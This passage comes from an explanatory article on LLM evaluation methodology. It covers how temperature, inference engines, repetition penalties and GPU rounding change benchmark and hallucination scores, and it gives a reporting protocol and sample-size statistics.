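Which model scores higher on arithmetic and code depends on the decoding setting. On arithmetic, Qwen2 leads by 0.6 points under greedy decoding but trails by 9 points at $T=1$. The knowledge scores change less, which is consistent with the temperature sweeps described earlier, where results on factual questions stayed nearly flat.

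Song and colleagues also include an arithmetic question that Qwen2 got right under greedy decoding but wrong in 89% of samples. A boy pays \$60 for ten karate classes, and the model must work out how many he can miss before the cost per class exceeds \$10. The greedy answer, 4, is correct, but the model reached it by subtracting the price of a class (\$6) from the number of classes (10). A grader that checks only the final number can't detect this faulty reasoning.

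Masoudian and colleagues ran the same three models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, through five inference frameworks on six benchmarks, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Even under greedy decoding, Llama-3.2-1B's scores on Ollama differed from the Transformers baseline by 5.5 points on average. Gemma's scores differed by at most 1 point on any framework.

Masoudian and colleagues' main result is that the framework alone accounts for about 39% of the variability under default settings. They divided the variance with greedy decoding (0.00074) by the variance with defaults (0.00190), and they warn that this isn't an exact causal decomposition. The 39% also includes more than differences in the engine's arithmetic. LangChain, one of the five frameworks, used the same weights and engine as the baseline but moved Llama's scores by 4.9 points because it handled the prompt differently.

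Under greedy decoding, vLLM matched the baseline for Llama and Gemma but differed by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5. Their explanation, vLLM's numerical methods, is doubtful because Qwen2.5 is also the only one of the three models with a default repetition penalty of 1.1 in Transformers, compared with 1.0 in vLLM. They don't list the penalty among the settings for the greedy runs. If they left it at its default, it could account for the difference, because it can change which token ranks first. When they matched the penalty in another condition, Qwen's average divergence on factual benchmarks across all frameworks fell from 1.7 points to 0.7, despite the added sampling noise.

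Pape and colleagues found direct evidence that this penalty affects benchmark scores. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model scored 78.5% with Transformers and 61.9% with Ollama, both under greedy decoding. Setting Ollama's penalty to 1.0 raised the score by 11.7 points. In a separate test, removing an extra start-of-text token that Ollama had added to the prompt raised it by 7.4 points.

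On SimpleQA Verified, the best and worst engines differed by only 0.4 to 1.4 points. Short answers give small differences fewer chances to grow, but the models also had little accuracy to lose, since all five scored below 30 and three scored below 7. Scores can also hide changes in individual answers. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model gave a different answer on Ollama for 27% of the questions, while its accuracy differed by 16.6 points.

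Readers often can't check these settings. Pape and colleagues used a language model to identify 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open-weight models locally. Of the 2,257 that offered no code, only 36% named the inference engine they used.

### Why temperature zero isn't fully reproducible

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, but its output can still differ between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

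A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU code splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, so other people's traffic can change the last digits of a user's logits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the main cause of nondeterminism isn't the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel threads finish, as is commonly thought, because a typical engine gives identical results if it receives exactly the same set of requests.

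Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at $T=0$ and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so different text doesn't always mean different facts. After the lab replaced the GPU code with versions that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

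That fix slows inference. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for the SGLang engine. An alternative is to stop grouping requests as they arrive, but *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, reports that this severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle.

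Small differences in the logits have the largest effect on long reasoning. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. These are the standard deviations of accuracy across the twelve, for two 16-bit number formats and one 32-bit format:

| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
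|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.2 points | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

MATH500 has 500 problems and AIME only 30, which explains much of the gap between the first two rows. BF16 keeps fewer digits than FP16, although both use 16 bits. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who reports a single greedy run.

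Rounding can change the greedy choice only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between their logits changed by about 0.12. In the Australian example, Sydney's logit is 0.35 higher than Canberra's, so a 0.12 shift wouldn't change the answer. Confident errors should therefore repeat on almost any hardware, though answers may vary when the top tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

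### One setting for every model, or each developer's own

An evaluator can run every model at one fixed setting to compare them under the same decoder, or run each at its developer's recommended setting to compare them as their developers advise people to use them.

However, the same temperature doesn't produce the same amount of randomness in every model. Some models La Rosa tested collapse at $T=1.3$ and others don't, so a comparison at that temperature would mostly measure how well each model handles high temperatures. Using each developer's recommended settings avoids this problem, but the scores then reflect both the model's abilities and the developer's choice of settings, which may have been made for chat or mathematics rather than factual accuracy.

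Confidence signals are especially hard to compare when each model runs at its recommended settings. Suppose two models each give one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. If the first is sampled at $T=1$ and the second at the 0.15 that Mistral suggests, the leading answer appears in 60% of the first model's samples and 94% of the second's. The second model would look far more certain, although both have the same distribution before temperature is applied.

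Hochlehnert and colleagues advise a third policy: tune the temperature and top-p for each model, then keep them the same across tasks. This shows how well each model can do, provided that the tuning questions aren't also the test questions. None of the three policies is wrong, but two models can swap ranks when the policy changes, as Qwen2 and Yi did on arithmetic. A study of how decoding affects hallucination needs to run every model on at least some of the same settings. If each model runs only at its own recommended setting, nobody can separate the effect of the setting from that of the model.

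### A protocol

Running three configurations covers most of these questions:

| Configuration | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Errors that remain without random draws |
| Developer's recommended settings | Errors that a typical user would see |
| T=1 without truncation | Answers in the model's own distribution |

A model may loop on a long task under greedy decoding, and a fragile model may produce gibberish at $T=1$. These failures are worth recording, so they don't justify leaving the configuration out.

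The evaluator should set every sampler parameter explicitly and publish the values, including temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p, the repetition penalty, the output limit and the order in which the engine applies them. Pape and colleagues also list the engine and its version, the exact model file and number format, the hardware, the handling of the prompt and any speed optimizations. Saving the final prompt as tokens would reveal an extra start-of-text token like the one Ollama added.

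It also helps to check that the engine applied the settings. On one type of hardware, Roig recorded the same fabrication rate for DeepSeek V3.1, 14.38%, at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. On another, the rate rose with temperature. Roig suspects that a difference between vLLM versions caused the discrepancy. Software that ignored the temperature would produce identical rates, and an evaluator could catch this by comparing a few answers from each setting.

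Repeating the main comparison on a second engine is a useful check. La Rosa did this for Llama-3.2-3B, which lost 38 points on GSM8K between $T=0.7$ and $T=1.3$ with llama.cpp and 40 points with Transformers. A setting can have a similar effect across engines even when the scores differ.

Each response should go into one of four groups: right, wrong, abstained or unfinished. A combined score can hide a large change in hallucinations. SimpleQA Verified uses an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones, which simplifies to

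$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N+A}$$

where $C$ is the number of correct answers, $A$ the number of attempts and $N$ the number of questions. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. Its score is 0.333, with 500 false answers. At another setting it attempts all 1,000 and gets 320 right. The score barely falls, to 0.320, but the number of false answers rises to 680. Unfinished responses need their own group because a longer output limit may fix them, which it won't do for a false answer.

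Every method in a comparison should get the same number of tuning attempts, which is the principle behind the min-p reanalysis. If 20 settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the best-scoring setting will look about 3.7 points better than it is, compared with about 2.3 points if there are only five settings. The same rule applies to confidence signals, including an established signal used as the baseline for a new one. After choosing a setting, the evaluator should measure it again on questions that were not used to choose it.

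When testing a confidence signal, the evaluator should grade the answer the user sees and compute the confidence score for that same answer, because background samples can agree with each other but not with it. If the signal uses token probabilities, the evaluator should take them before temperature, top-p or top-k changes them, or report that they were taken afterwards.

The displayed answer and the background samples should have separate temperature settings. Otherwise, a higher AUROC may only reflect more errors that are easy to detect. One test can keep the displayed answers fixed and draw background samples at $T=0.5$, 1 and 1.5. A second can vary the temperature of the displayed answer while keeping the background samples fixed. A developer whose product samples its answers should generate the displayed answers at the product's temperature.

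### How many samples and how many questions

Sampled runs need repetition, but repetition removes only part of the uncertainty. If question $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of getting a right answer, the variance of the average accuracy over $N$ questions with $K$ samples each is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\,[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{K}\right)$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions, since another set of 500 might be easier or harder. The second comes from random sampling, and only it shrinks as $K$ grows.

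Suppose a test has 500 questions, and a model has a 0.9 chance of correctly answering each of 200 questions, a 0.5 chance on each of another 200 and a 0.2 chance on each of the last 100. Its average accuracy is 60%. The variance between questions is 0.072 and the average sampling variance is 0.168, for a total of 0.24. With one sample per question, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.24/500}$, or 2.2 points, and the 95% interval is about ±4.3 points. Eight samples per question reduce the average sampling variance to 0.021 and the interval to ±2.7 points, while unlimited samples would still leave an interval of ±2.4 points.

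Answers to many short factual questions vary less than that, because a model gets the question either consistently right or consistently wrong. Suppose a second model is always right on 280 questions, always wrong on 180 and right half the time on the other 40. Its accuracy is also 60%, but its sampling variance is only 0.02.

| Model | One sample | Eight samples | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
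| Varied answers | ±4.3 points | ±2.7 | ±2.4 |
| Mostly fixed answers | ±4.3 | ±4.1 | ±4.1 |

For the second model, eight times the computation barely reduces the margin of error. Asking 4,000 different questions once each would take the same number of answers and give a margin of ±1.5 points for either model. That is practical when a program generates the questions, as in Roig's test.

An evaluator who treats the 4,000 answers from 500 questions as independent will also get ±1.5, which is wrong for both models. La Rosa avoids this error with a bootstrap by question. The method repeatedly resamples the questions with replacement, keeping all the answers to each question together. The spread of the averages across these samples gives the interval.

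Repetition helps much more when the aim is to compare two settings on the same questions. If the first model's chance of a right answer changes by the same amount on every question, the differences between easy and hard questions cancel out and only the sampling variance remains. The interval for the difference between settings is then ±5.1 points with one sample per setting and ±1.8 with eight. If a new temperature raises that chance on some questions and lowers it on others, the cancellation is incomplete and the interval is wider.

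All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent, which may not hold in real benchmarks. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of the original SimpleQA questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that is bad at one of these is probably bad at most of them, so they provide less information than 119 independent questions would. In such cases, the bootstrap should resample whole groups of related questions.
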